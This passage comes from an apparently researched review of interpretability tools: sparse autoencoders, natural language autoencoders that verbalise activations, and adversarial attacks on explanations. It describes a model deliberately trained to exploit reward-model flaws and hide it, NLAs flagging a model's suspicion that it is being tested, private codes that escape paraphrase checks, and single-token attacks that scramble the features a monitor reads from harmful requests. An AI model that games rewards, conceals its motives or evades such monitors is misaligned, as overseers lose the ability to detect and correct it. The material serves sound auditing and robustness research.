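Heap and colleagues also found evidence in favor of sparse autoencoders. They measured whether each feature responded to one word or to many. In random networks, most features responded to only one or a few words at every layer, whereas in trained networks they responded to a wider range of words in the later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The autoencoders were evidently picking up something that the trained networks had learned, even though the standard scores did not reflect it.

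Paulo and Belrose don't recommend abandoning the method. They regard its features as a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Another defence is that people can test a label by strengthening its direction and watching how the model's behaviour changes. Espinosa Zarlenga cites studies in which this produced targeted changes. However, Korznikov and colleagues' restricted autoencoders did as well as ordinary ones on a test of such edits (0.73 against 0.72). A successful edit shows that a direction can influence the model, but not that finding it required training the autoencoder.

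The safest use of sparse autoencoders may be to find ideas that people can test in some other way. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argued for this in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. *BehaviorBox* (2025), for example, trains a sparse autoencoder on representations of words combined with the probabilities that language models give them, to find kinds of text on which one model does better than another. If a label suggests that a model is worse at legal citations, anyone can collect new citations and check, so it matters little whether another training run would have found the same feature.

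Developers can also include named concepts in training. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains part of a sparse autoencoder to predict chosen concepts and where they appear in an image, and leaves the rest free to find others. The named part reconstructed faces better than backgrounds, as expected, since all its concepts were facial features. But the training labels come from a vision-language model and a segmentation model, so the names depend on two more opaque networks.

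### What a name adds

Naming a concept lets users check the network's score for it and dispute it. A user who reads "blue wings: 0.83" can look at the bird. Training on named concepts can also improve the network. Koh and colleagues trained networks on images of birds pasted onto backgrounds that matched their species, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The concept models were wrong about 48 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for a standard network.

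But if the wings are blue, the user has confirmed only that the claim about the bird is true. The score may have come from the beak, and the final step may be using the score's second decimal place to identify the species. A developer can test the first possibility by recolouring the wings in the photograph and checking whether the score changes. They can test the second by replacing the scores with the true concepts and checking whether the answers get worse. Worse answers show that the model leaks, but a model can leak even if its answers don't get worse, as Parisini and colleagues found with models that were given corrected concepts during training.

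## Does putting the explanation into words solve the problem?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences that are part of its training, unlike the labels on a sparse autoencoder's directions. These sentences can express things nobody would have thought to put on a list of concepts, such as that the explained model seems to suspect it is being tested. However, training rewards the sentences for helping a second model rebuild the activation, not for being true.

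### How an NLA learns to describe an activation

The verbalizer and the reconstructor are both modified copies of the explained model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use them in three steps:

1. The explained model reads a text, and the researchers save its activation at one layer and one position.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which this activation takes the place of one word's vector. It writes four or five short passages about the activation.
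3. The reconstructor reads only those passages and produces a vector that should match the activation. It has the explained model's layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a final learned adjustment.

Training tries to minimise the loss

L = average of ‖h − r(t)‖²

where h is the activation, t is the verbalizer's text and r(t) is the reconstructor's vector. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the NLA only has to recover its direction. They report results as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

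FVE = 1 − L / L₀

L₀ is the loss from ignoring the text and always guessing the average activation. If L₀ were 0.8 and the NLA's loss were 0.24, the FVE would be 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense at step 2 because it has never been given an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a supervised warm start. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet stopped. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

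The verbalizer then writes texts about new activations, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write texts that lead to good reconstructions. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the same texts, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### The loss requires neither readable nor true text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves point out that nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable by a person, or its meaning to relate to the activation. If the verbalizer wrote "banana" whenever an activation concerned the law, and the reconstructor learned to turn "banana" into a vector for the law, the loss would be just as low as if the verbalizer had written "law".

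In early experiments without the warm start, some runs also ended in garbled text even though the FVE was rising. The texts are readable because of the warm start and the style penalty, not because of the reconstruction loss.

There is still reason to expect the text to be mostly true. After the warm start, both models use words in roughly their ordinary senses, so an accurate description should be an easy way to improve the reconstruction. Experiments are needed to show whether training actually produces accurate descriptions.

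### Evidence that the text reflects the activation

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line about a starving rabbit. At the end of the first line, before Claude had begun the second, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added a scaled version of the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude then wrote a line that fitted the edit, such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

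This shows that the reconstructor turned the words into a direction that affects the rhyme, though some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's behaviour.

The edit could also have worked simply by pushing the model towards the word "mouse". A second experiment makes this less likely, because the edited words did not name the new answer. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model usually answered with an even number when a user asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and applied the difference as before, the model gave odd numbers much more often. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

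NLAs have also led to discoveries that people could check without them. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's texts referred to Russian well before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible clue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The texts led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data.

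A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. It had learned from an invented research paper that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, share certain flaws, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. It exploited these flaws and hid that it was doing so. An automated auditor had to find out why the model behaved oddly. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

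Most audits still failed, and explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual flaws but not reward models. An explanation that does not mention a motive is therefore weak evidence that there is none. The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the dishonest model, which had the invented paper in its parameters, so the idea might have come from those parameters rather than from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor looking for leads, but it does matter if the text is supposed to report what a particular activation contains.

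Finally, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden coding of the "banana" kind. They paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. If the two models had been relying on odd word choices, reconstruction should have become much worse, but the FVE fell only slightly.

### Invented details

Researchers call an NLA's false statements about the input "confabulations". For the carrot couplet, one explanation included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the input. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

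Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common, but that statements about the general theme were true more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the texts for several neighbouring words were also more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

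Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each NLA explanation into claims and compared them with the source. The source contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims. In an example from one of their own NLAs, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's text gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

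The released NLAs' texts were still informative. A language model that saw only the NLA's text could pick the real continuation of the source from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. In the singer's case, the text correctly indicated that the source was about somebody's real name but gave the wrong name.

If training for better reconstruction also made explanations more truthful, confabulation should decline as training continues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat in the Claude models. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models and found that it rose as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and judges, so it's hard to say which result is more typical, but neither found a decline. Lek and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations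 about equally well, but their explanations differed in plausibility.

Researchers can instead train a model, called an activation oracle, to answer specific questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in. The oracle learns from activations paired with questions whose answers are known, whereas an NLA needs no known answers after its warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalizers into oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 per cent. The oracles also invented things. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one gave an explanation about memorable brand names.

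An oracle can also guess an answer from the question itself. If researchers ask whether the explained model has inferred that a user speaks Russian, "yes" could be a plausible guess. An NLA explanation that mentions Russian when no question has suggested it is better evidence of that inference.

### Does a good reconstruction vouch for each claim?

A direct test is to change one claim in the explanation and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) did this for 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The score was the similarity between the reconstruction and the activation, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The NLA's texts scored 0.84. Dingeto called a claim grounded if changing it lowered the score by more than a set threshold. Only about 2 per cent of the claims were grounded.

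This does not mean that 98 per cent were false, since a claim can be true without affecting the score. The remaining 2 per cent or so is also a lower bound on the share that does affect it. In a related control, Dingeto's method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the real share would be between 7 and 8 per cent. Either way, a reader can learn almost nothing from the 0.84 about most of the individual claims.

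The score depended mainly on the gist of the text. It fell only to 0.75 after a paraphrase but dropped to 0.04 when Dingeto masked all the nouns and other content words. Dingeto also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read facts directly from the activations. The probes recovered the gist about three times as accurately as specific facts. Many of the details were apparently not in the activation, at least not in a form these probes could read, so the verbalizer had little to base them on.

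*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes two abilities: identifying which activation a text describes, and telling a true account of that activation from a false one. A high score can lead people to confuse them. Someone overseeing a model needs the second, but NLA training rewards only the first, because the loss compares each reconstruction with a single activation and never compares rival accounts.

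Denamganaï tested both on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using 40 conversations. The NLA's reconstructor acted as the judge by converting each account into a vector and measuring how close that vector was to the real activation. This should be easier than a human overseer's task, since a person never sees the activation in a form they could compare with the account.

In the first test, the judge compared the NLA's text for each conversation with its texts for eight other conversations. It chose the right one in all 320 comparisons. In the second test, the judge compared the NLA's text with a version in which another language model had altered a single claim, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". It chose the original only 60.2 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Only 35 conversations had usable alterations, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from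 47 to 73 per cent, so the result is compatible with guessing.

A false word barely increases the reconstruction error because it moves the reconstruction only slightly, and almost at right angles to the existing error. The reconstruction already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees, and changing one word moves it by only 1.6 degrees. Similarly, someone who stands 22 metres from a post and steps 1.6 metres sideways ends up 22.06 metres away. The false accounts increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

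Besides coming from a small sample, the 60.2 per cent figure depends on Denamganaï's assumption that the NLA's original text is true. Lek and colleagues found that the source did not support most claims in a released NLA's texts for the same model. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50 per cent because the judge would have no reason to prefer either. The geometry is less affected, because it shows that the score barely changes after a one-word edit of any kind.

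### Private codes

Two models trained together can also come to use words in ways that only they can decode. To look for this, Dingeto trained small language models on made-up stories with five known details each. Three details came before the point where Dingeto read the activation, and the other two came after it, so the activation could not contain those two.

The table shows the NLA's text for one story and how much the reconstruction score fell when Dingeto changed each detail. The last column is for a model trained with RECAP, a remedy Dingeto proposes.

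| Detail | In the story | Ordinary model: NLA's text (fall in score) | RECAP model: NLA's text (fall in score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia (0.01) | Mia (0.33) |
| Place | forest | market (0.10) | forest (0.32) |
| Object | compass | mirror (0.11) | compass (0.33) |
| Later activity | juggle | paint (0.14) | juggle (0.00) |
| Later find | bead | shell (0.00) | acorn (0.00) |

With the ordinary model, the whole text scored 0.94. The true name contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction, while three false details helped it. The reconstructor had evidently learned to treat "market" as a signal for something other than a market.

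To confirm that such signals were private, Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's texts. For the details that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the score fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims still affected the score. Codes appeared in all five runs of ordinary training.

It is less clear whether NLAs for large models develop such codes. The paraphrase tests on Claude found little sign of them. Denamganaï expected to find a private dialect in the Qwen NLA, but rewording by an outside model typically caused a loss of only 2.1 per cent of the distance to an unrelated text. But about one rewording in twenty did much more damage, and nothing in the wording showed which ones would. Dingeto's own tests on the released Qwen NLA also suggested that it relies on the gist of the text rather than on codes.

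Private codes are probably a real outcome of this kind of training, but not the main problem in the released NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would produce such codes, although they haven't seen this in their runs. So even if one version of an NLA passes a paraphrase test, a version trained for longer might fail it.

### Pointing to a state and saying what it does

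Most of these experiments concern claims about the input, which a reader can check. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, are more concerned about claims that describe what an activation does. They imagine an NLA text with two parts:

- The activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately".
- It is the model deciding to soften bad news.

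Most people would call the second part the explanation, but the first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the second part would not change the score. Replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only if the new words shifted the reconstructed vector.

The experiments with "mouse" and "penalty" seem to count against this argument, because words about plans and rewards changed the reconstruction and then the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can move the vector, but reply that the movement counts toward the score whether or not the activation plays the role the words describe. In both experiments, the evidence came from the explained model's later behaviour, not from the reconstruction score.

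Their objection applies directly to one of Anthropic's main uses of NLAs, detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reports that NLA texts showed signs of such suspicion on 26 per cent of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. In two further checks, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower this measure, and that adding a vector associated with being tested raised it.

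Šekrst and Geld accept that these checks show that something in the model differs between tests and ordinary use, but they deny that the checks show it to be a belief about being tested. An activation that only recorded that a prompt looked artificial, or was laid out like a benchmark, would pass the same checks.

They also object to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' advice to treat NLA texts as hypotheses and confirm them in other ways. This worked for the Russian replies because someone could find the faulty training data. The advice matters most for hidden motives and strategic deception, which NLAs are meant to catch, but it is also hardest to follow there because often nobody has the data or a known answer to compare with.

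This problem is serious but not hopeless. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing a claim about an activation's role, reconstructing the activation from both versions, and using the difference to test whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. They would also print checkable and uncheckable claims separately and report how often an NLA's checkable claims are false. That rate would serve as a minimum error rate for the uncheckable ones.

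### Do the sentences add anything to the transcript?

An NLA's explanation could be accurate but of little use if a careful reader of the conversation could have reached the same conclusions. Dingeto cites a 2025 study by Millicent Li and others, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, for the finding that many of the tasks used to test verbalizers can be solved without access to the model's internals. Lek and colleagues cite the study's later version for a related concern, that a verbalizer's text can reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge instead of the explained model's activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably do well on the tests they used to track training.

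Bazzani and Mossing (2026) designed tests to answer this objection in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Mossing had also worked on the original NLA study. The tests used facts that the open model Qwen3-8B might pick up from a text but could not easily report: the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for these facts in 32 wordings, giving it either the document itself or NLA texts for a few activations from the document. It did better with the NLA texts than with the document for almost every wording.

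This is good evidence that an NLA can bring out information that the explained model has but does not report when asked. It doesn't show that the information is missing from the document, because a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when given the document alone. Developers auditing their most capable model may have no stronger model to use, so the NLA's advantage could still matter to them.

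The results were less encouraging for questions about causes. In another test, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions after seeing 30 examples in which a black square marked the correct option. In the last question, the square marked a wrong option. The NLA's text was supposed to reveal whether the model gave a wrong answer because of the square or would have given it anyway. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of the improved NLA designs helped.

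Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a 2026 study in which Karvonen and colleagues tried to determine whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several interpretability techniques, including NLAs, were no more useful for this than reading the transcript. This limit is significant because explaining a decision largely means saying what would have changed it.

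### Can different training make the text more truthful?

Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true claims directly. A language model scored each NLA text for accuracy by comparing it with the source and with likely continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims, mainly because it became vaguer. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA invented references to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained for accuracy described a "likely university setting".

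Using the reward only for a final 50 training steps worked better, substantially improving the accuracy of checkable claims without making the texts much vaguer. However, the judge was instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, because it could not verify them. The reward therefore applied only to claims that a reader could already check. It might also improve the others, if accuracy carries over from one kind to the other, but Bazzani and Mossing did not test this.

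Dingeto had tried a different reward, which the NLA earned by making claims that affect the reconstruction. The NLA raised its score by reorganising its sentences, but an independent check found no increase in grounded claims.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and the text reveals that it is horizontal. The reconstructor still has to choose between left and right. If it guesses left, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the text, guessing left gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The text gets no reward because it doesn't reduce the average error, even though it rules out half of the possibilities.

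In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and must use the text to help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, knowing that the activation is horizontal is enough to identify it as right, so the text now earns a reward. The table compares Flow-NLA with the ordinary method. Its accuracy figures measure how well another language model could answer questions about the source from the NLA's text alone.

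| Explained model | Claims without support, ordinary NLA | Claims without support, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, ordinary NLA | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims for all three models, with almost no change in accuracy, but most of its claims still had no support in the source. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their method also rewards text for predicting the activation and may still favour unsupported wording.

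RECAP changes the explained model instead of the NLA. While the model learns to predict text, Dingeto also trains simple linear predictors to read chosen facts from its activations:

total loss = language loss + w × loss of the predictors

The second term trains the model to store those facts where a linear probe can find them, and w sets the term's weight. In the story experiment, the private codes disappeared, and explanations from NLAs trained on the new models gave the chosen details correctly almost every time. The new models were only negligibly worse at language prediction.

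The method worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. Dingeto chose 64 words and measured how often an NLA was right when it said one of them was in the context. The figure rose from 6 to 44 per cent, so more than half of these mentions were still wrong. Given one true and one false mention, a new probe ranked the true one higher about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a model without RECAP.

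The probe still worked when Dingeto replaced true words with whichever false ones reduced the reconstruction score least. It ranked true words above these false ones 95 per cent of the time, while the probe for the ordinary model did no better than chance. Editing the text does not change the activation that the probe reads, even though the edited text can keep a good reconstruction score.

RECAP has major limitations. It gave no advantage for words outside the chosen 64. Developers have to build it into training, and most of its benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. It also shows only that a fact is stored in the activation, not that the model uses it. Once a probe can check a fact directly, the NLA is mainly useful for suggesting which facts to check.

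### How developers use NLAs now

An NLA writes up to about 500 tokens, or word fragments, for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so they read selected passages, look for recurring themes, and try to confirm them with other methods. In one case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492, but Opus 4.6 ignored that result and reported the correct answer, 491. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate analysis, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this.

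Demand for such tools is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely towards safety work with nearer benefits. Anthropic now builds some of its monitors for deployed models on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

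## How can a small change to the input falsify an explanation?

An attacker can deliberately make an explanation misleading by changing the input so slightly that nobody notices. Hoffmann and colleagues used this kind of change to make a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's stomach. Explanations can also mislead people by accident, as when a decoder omits a feature or a verbalizer invents a name.

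### Keeping the decision and changing the reasons

The attacker looks for a changed input, x + δ, that meets three conditions:

- The decision stays the same.
- The change δ stays within a small limit, such as 8 brightness levels out of 255 for any pixel.
- The explanation moves towards one that the attacker has chosen, or as far as possible from the original.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, combined the first and third conditions in a loss for heat maps:

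L = ‖h(x + δ) − t‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the heat map, t is the heat map the attacker wants, g is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two terms.

The earlier bird classifier shows how an explanation can change while the decision stays the same. Its weights for "wing bars" and "red throat" were 2 and 3 for one species and 1 and 4 for a rival, and scores of 0.9 and 0.1 favoured the first. If an attacker shifts the concept scores to 0.6 and 0.5, the first species gets 2.7 points and the rival 2.6. The classifier still picks the first species, but more than half of its points now come from a red throat that the bird doesn't have. A model with a hundred concepts allows far more such shifts.

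A small change to an image can cause a large shift in a learned encoder's output. Suppose one latent number is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If random noise moves each pixel up or down by 8 levels, most of the effects cancel out, and the latent number typically shifts by about 8. An attacker who knows the weights can move each pixel by the same 8 levels, but raise those with positive weights and lower the others. The effects then add up, and the latent number shifts by 800.

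Deep encoders are more complicated than a weighted sum but have the same weakness. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an experiment in which Sabour and others barely altered an image, yet gave it nearly the same internal representation as a second image. When they converted that representation back into a picture, it resembled the second image.

### Why heat maps can turn so easily

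Early studies of these attacks used heat maps, which need no separate encoder. Others had already shown that small changes to an image could scramble its heat map, but Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker could choose the new heat map. They tested six heat-map methods on 100 images each, and the altered images produced heat maps that closely matched those of unrelated images. For example, an altered image of a dog produced the heat map of a cat. The network classified every altered image as before. They used the network's gradients to find the changes, so an attacker needs a copy of the network.

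They traced the problem to geometry. The simplest heat map is the gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. If we think of the output as the height of a landscape, the gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour line. An attacker who wants to keep the output constant has to walk along the contour. A one-metre walk turns the uphill direction by about 6 degrees on a circular contour with a radius of 10 metres, but by about 57 degrees if the radius is one metre.

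Dombrowski and colleagues proved the general version for smooth networks:

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q)

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the strongest curvature in the area, and d is the distance from p to q along the contour. Many networks use ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The contours of these networks consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp corners, where the gradient's direction can change abruptly.

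Calculating the heat maps with a smoother function in place of ReLU reduces the problem. When Dombrowski and colleagues did this, the altered images again produced heat maps like those of the originals, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed heat maps worked less well. The original network still makes the decisions, so accuracy does not fall, but the heat map now describes a slightly different network.

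### Attacks on a model's own concepts

Zheng and colleagues, who had made PrototypeDL match a handwritten 2 to a 0, used the same approach on a self-explaining neural network (SENN). SENN describes each digit with the values of 12 learned concepts, multiplies those values by weights and adds up the results. An altered 9 had concept values close to those of a 2, but the network still classified it as a 9. Across the test set, the concept values of altered digits were often closer to those of a digit from another class than an ordinary digit's values are to those of the nearest digit in its own class.

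PrototypeDL had satisfied SENN's stability requirement, which measures instability as the change in the weights divided by the change in the concepts. An attack that changes the concepts a lot but leaves the weights alone lowers this ratio, so the explanation counts as more stable.

The attacker in these experiments needs access to the full model. Zheng and colleagues also allowed each pixel to change by up to 30 per cent of the brightness range, roughly ten times the limit in the experiment with the bird's stomach. People may be able to see changes that large, even if the digit is still easy to recognise.

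In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) attacked concept bottleneck models that identify birds and grade arthritis in knee X-rays. They also assumed full access to the model. They tried to erase concepts the model had found, to introduce new ones, and to do both at once, without changing the model's answer.

With joint training, the attack erased 66 per cent of the targeted bird concepts. For the X-rays, a concept counted as erased if its value changed by more than 2, and the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time. In one X-ray, the score for bone spurs rose sharply while the arthritis grade stayed the same. A doctor who believed the score might treat a problem that the patient doesn't have. Sequential training was somewhat safer, with success rates of 56 per cent for birds and 54 per cent for X-rays. When the attack on birds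 erased and introduced concepts together, the lists of concepts before and after shared only about a fifth of their combined entries.

### Altering the examples that define a concept

An attacker can also leave the explained input alone and alter the images that define a concept in Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a post-hoc method. To find out whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher runs striped images and random images through the classifier and fits a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The direction at right angles to the boundary is the concept vector for stripes. If moving a zebra photograph's activation in that direction raises the score for "zebra", stripes count as important under TCAV.

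Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered 40 striped images by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel. In four layers of the classifier, TCAV's scores for how important stripes are for recognising zebras fell from between 0.66 and 0.90 to between 0.17 and 0.44. In the example that gave the paper its title, altered pictures of corgis made "corgi" look important for recognising honeycombs. The effect varied between layers, and in some cases the scores hardly fell.

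The attacker needs to be able to change the concept images and needs a copy of the classifier or a substitute for it. Changes calculated for one classifier also lowered the scores for stripes in two others with quite different designs. Developers tend to reuse concept images, so one altered set could distort many explanations.

Combining information from several layers slightly reduces the effect of such an attack. *GCAV* (2025) describes a similar attack that raised the score for "dotted" in zebras from 0.52 to 0.96 in the attacked layer. The average score across layers rose by 62 per cent with ordinary TCAV and by 43 per cent with a method that combines the layers.

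### Moving a point on a map

Two-dimensional maps of data are vulnerable to attack if a neural network draws them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Aided Visualizations*, Fujiwara, Kucher and colleagues (2024) attacked parametric UMAP, a version of UMAP in which a trained network places each new record on the map. Their data consisted of 13 measurements for each of 178 wines from three grape varieties. The attacks did not have to preserve a decision, since the map itself was what people would see and interpret.

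One attack required only submitting records and looking at the map. Adding 10 to one wine's normalised flavanoid value moved it from the third variety's cluster to a spot near the first variety's. The map didn't show the wine as an outlier, but the change was not small. No real wine had a value near that high, so someone who checked the data could have spotted it.

For a more precise attack, Fujiwara and colleagues trained their own imitation of the mapping network on many records and their positions. They could then place a wine close to any chosen spot by changing just two measurements. Interactive maps often let users look up the data behind each dot, which an attacker could use to train the imitation. The researchers suspect that the attacks work because the network's output changes almost linearly as a measurement increases.

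### One word against a sparse autoencoder

Anyone who writes a prompt controls a language model's input, so input attacks are a practical concern for developers who monitor a model through its sparse autoencoder features. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker can alter these features by replacing or adding a single token. They tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3 8B, with autoencoders of about 16,000 to 131,000 features. Their method for choosing the token requires the language model's gradients and the autoencoder's weights.

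The attacker had several tasks, most of which were scored by overlap, the share of the most active features that two texts have in common. In the main experiment, the original texts were harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B.

- **Scrambling the features:** One token reduced the overlap with the original text to between 20 and 30 per cent.
- **Imitating an unrelated text:** One token nearly doubled the overlap with the chosen text. In a request for a tutorial on insider trading, replacing "commit" with "Ethereum" raised the overlap with a question about analogue watches from 28.7 to 57.9 per cent.
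- **Switching single features on or off:** More than 60 per cent of the selected features could be manipulated, and about 90 per cent when the aim was to switch them off.

The only thing the attack consistently failed to do was switch on the features that were least active for the original text, probably because some features never activate on any text. The reported figures are averages over every position in the text, so an attacker who chose the best position would do better. Texts altered to attack one language model also worked on the others, though less well.

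Li and colleagues report that the attacks did not notably affect the language model's own activations. They based this conclusion on probes that read one broad property from the activations, such as whether a request was harmful. The probes missed this property at most 4.5 percentage points more often in the altered texts, and at most 2.3 points more often in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

This is good evidence that the broad property was still there. It doesn't show that the activations stayed where they were, because an activation can move a long way in directions the probe doesn't measure. "Ethereum insider trading" also means something different from "commit insider trading", so some of the new features may have reflected a real change in what the model represented.

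A person reading the prompt would notice many of these changes, since the added tokens include stray programming terms, but someone who saw only the list of features would not. The most worrying result for a monitor is that most of a harmful request's main autoencoder features can change while a simple probe can still identify the request as harmful.

### How much goes wrong without an attacker?

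A successful attack shows the worst that a search could find, which may be much worse than what happens in ordinary use. For comparison, Li and colleagues had another language model produce 50 variants of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The overlap with the original fell to between 66 and 73 per cent, against 20 to 30 per cent after the attack. No synonym switched any of the selected features on or off.

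There is a similar gap with images. In Brown and Kvinge's zebra experiment, random noise lowered the scores for stripes to between 0.61 and 0.67, well above the scores after the attack. Most scores barely changed, but one fell from 0.90 to 0.62, so noise alone can sometimes lower a score substantially.

Ordinary rewording does more damage to rare features. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k highest-scoring features. If k is 2 and the top three scores are 5.00, 2.01 and 2.00, a paraphrase that lowers the second score by 0.02 makes the third feature replace the second. In the experiments, features closest to the cutoff disappeared after a paraphrase 94.1 per cent of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6 per cent of the time.

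Raising k from 32 to 128 improved the reconstruction of the activations, but the share of rare features that survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent. Huang and colleagues then trained the autoencoder to keep features in the same order when the wording changed, which raised survival by 8.8 percentage points. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) suggests that the autoencoder may also stop detecting features when newly active ones interfere with them.

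### Can't any neural network be attacked like this?

Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make a classifier give the wrong answer. A sceptic might say that attacks on explanations only repeat this finding. An accurate explanation of a fragile network should change when the network's internal computation changes.

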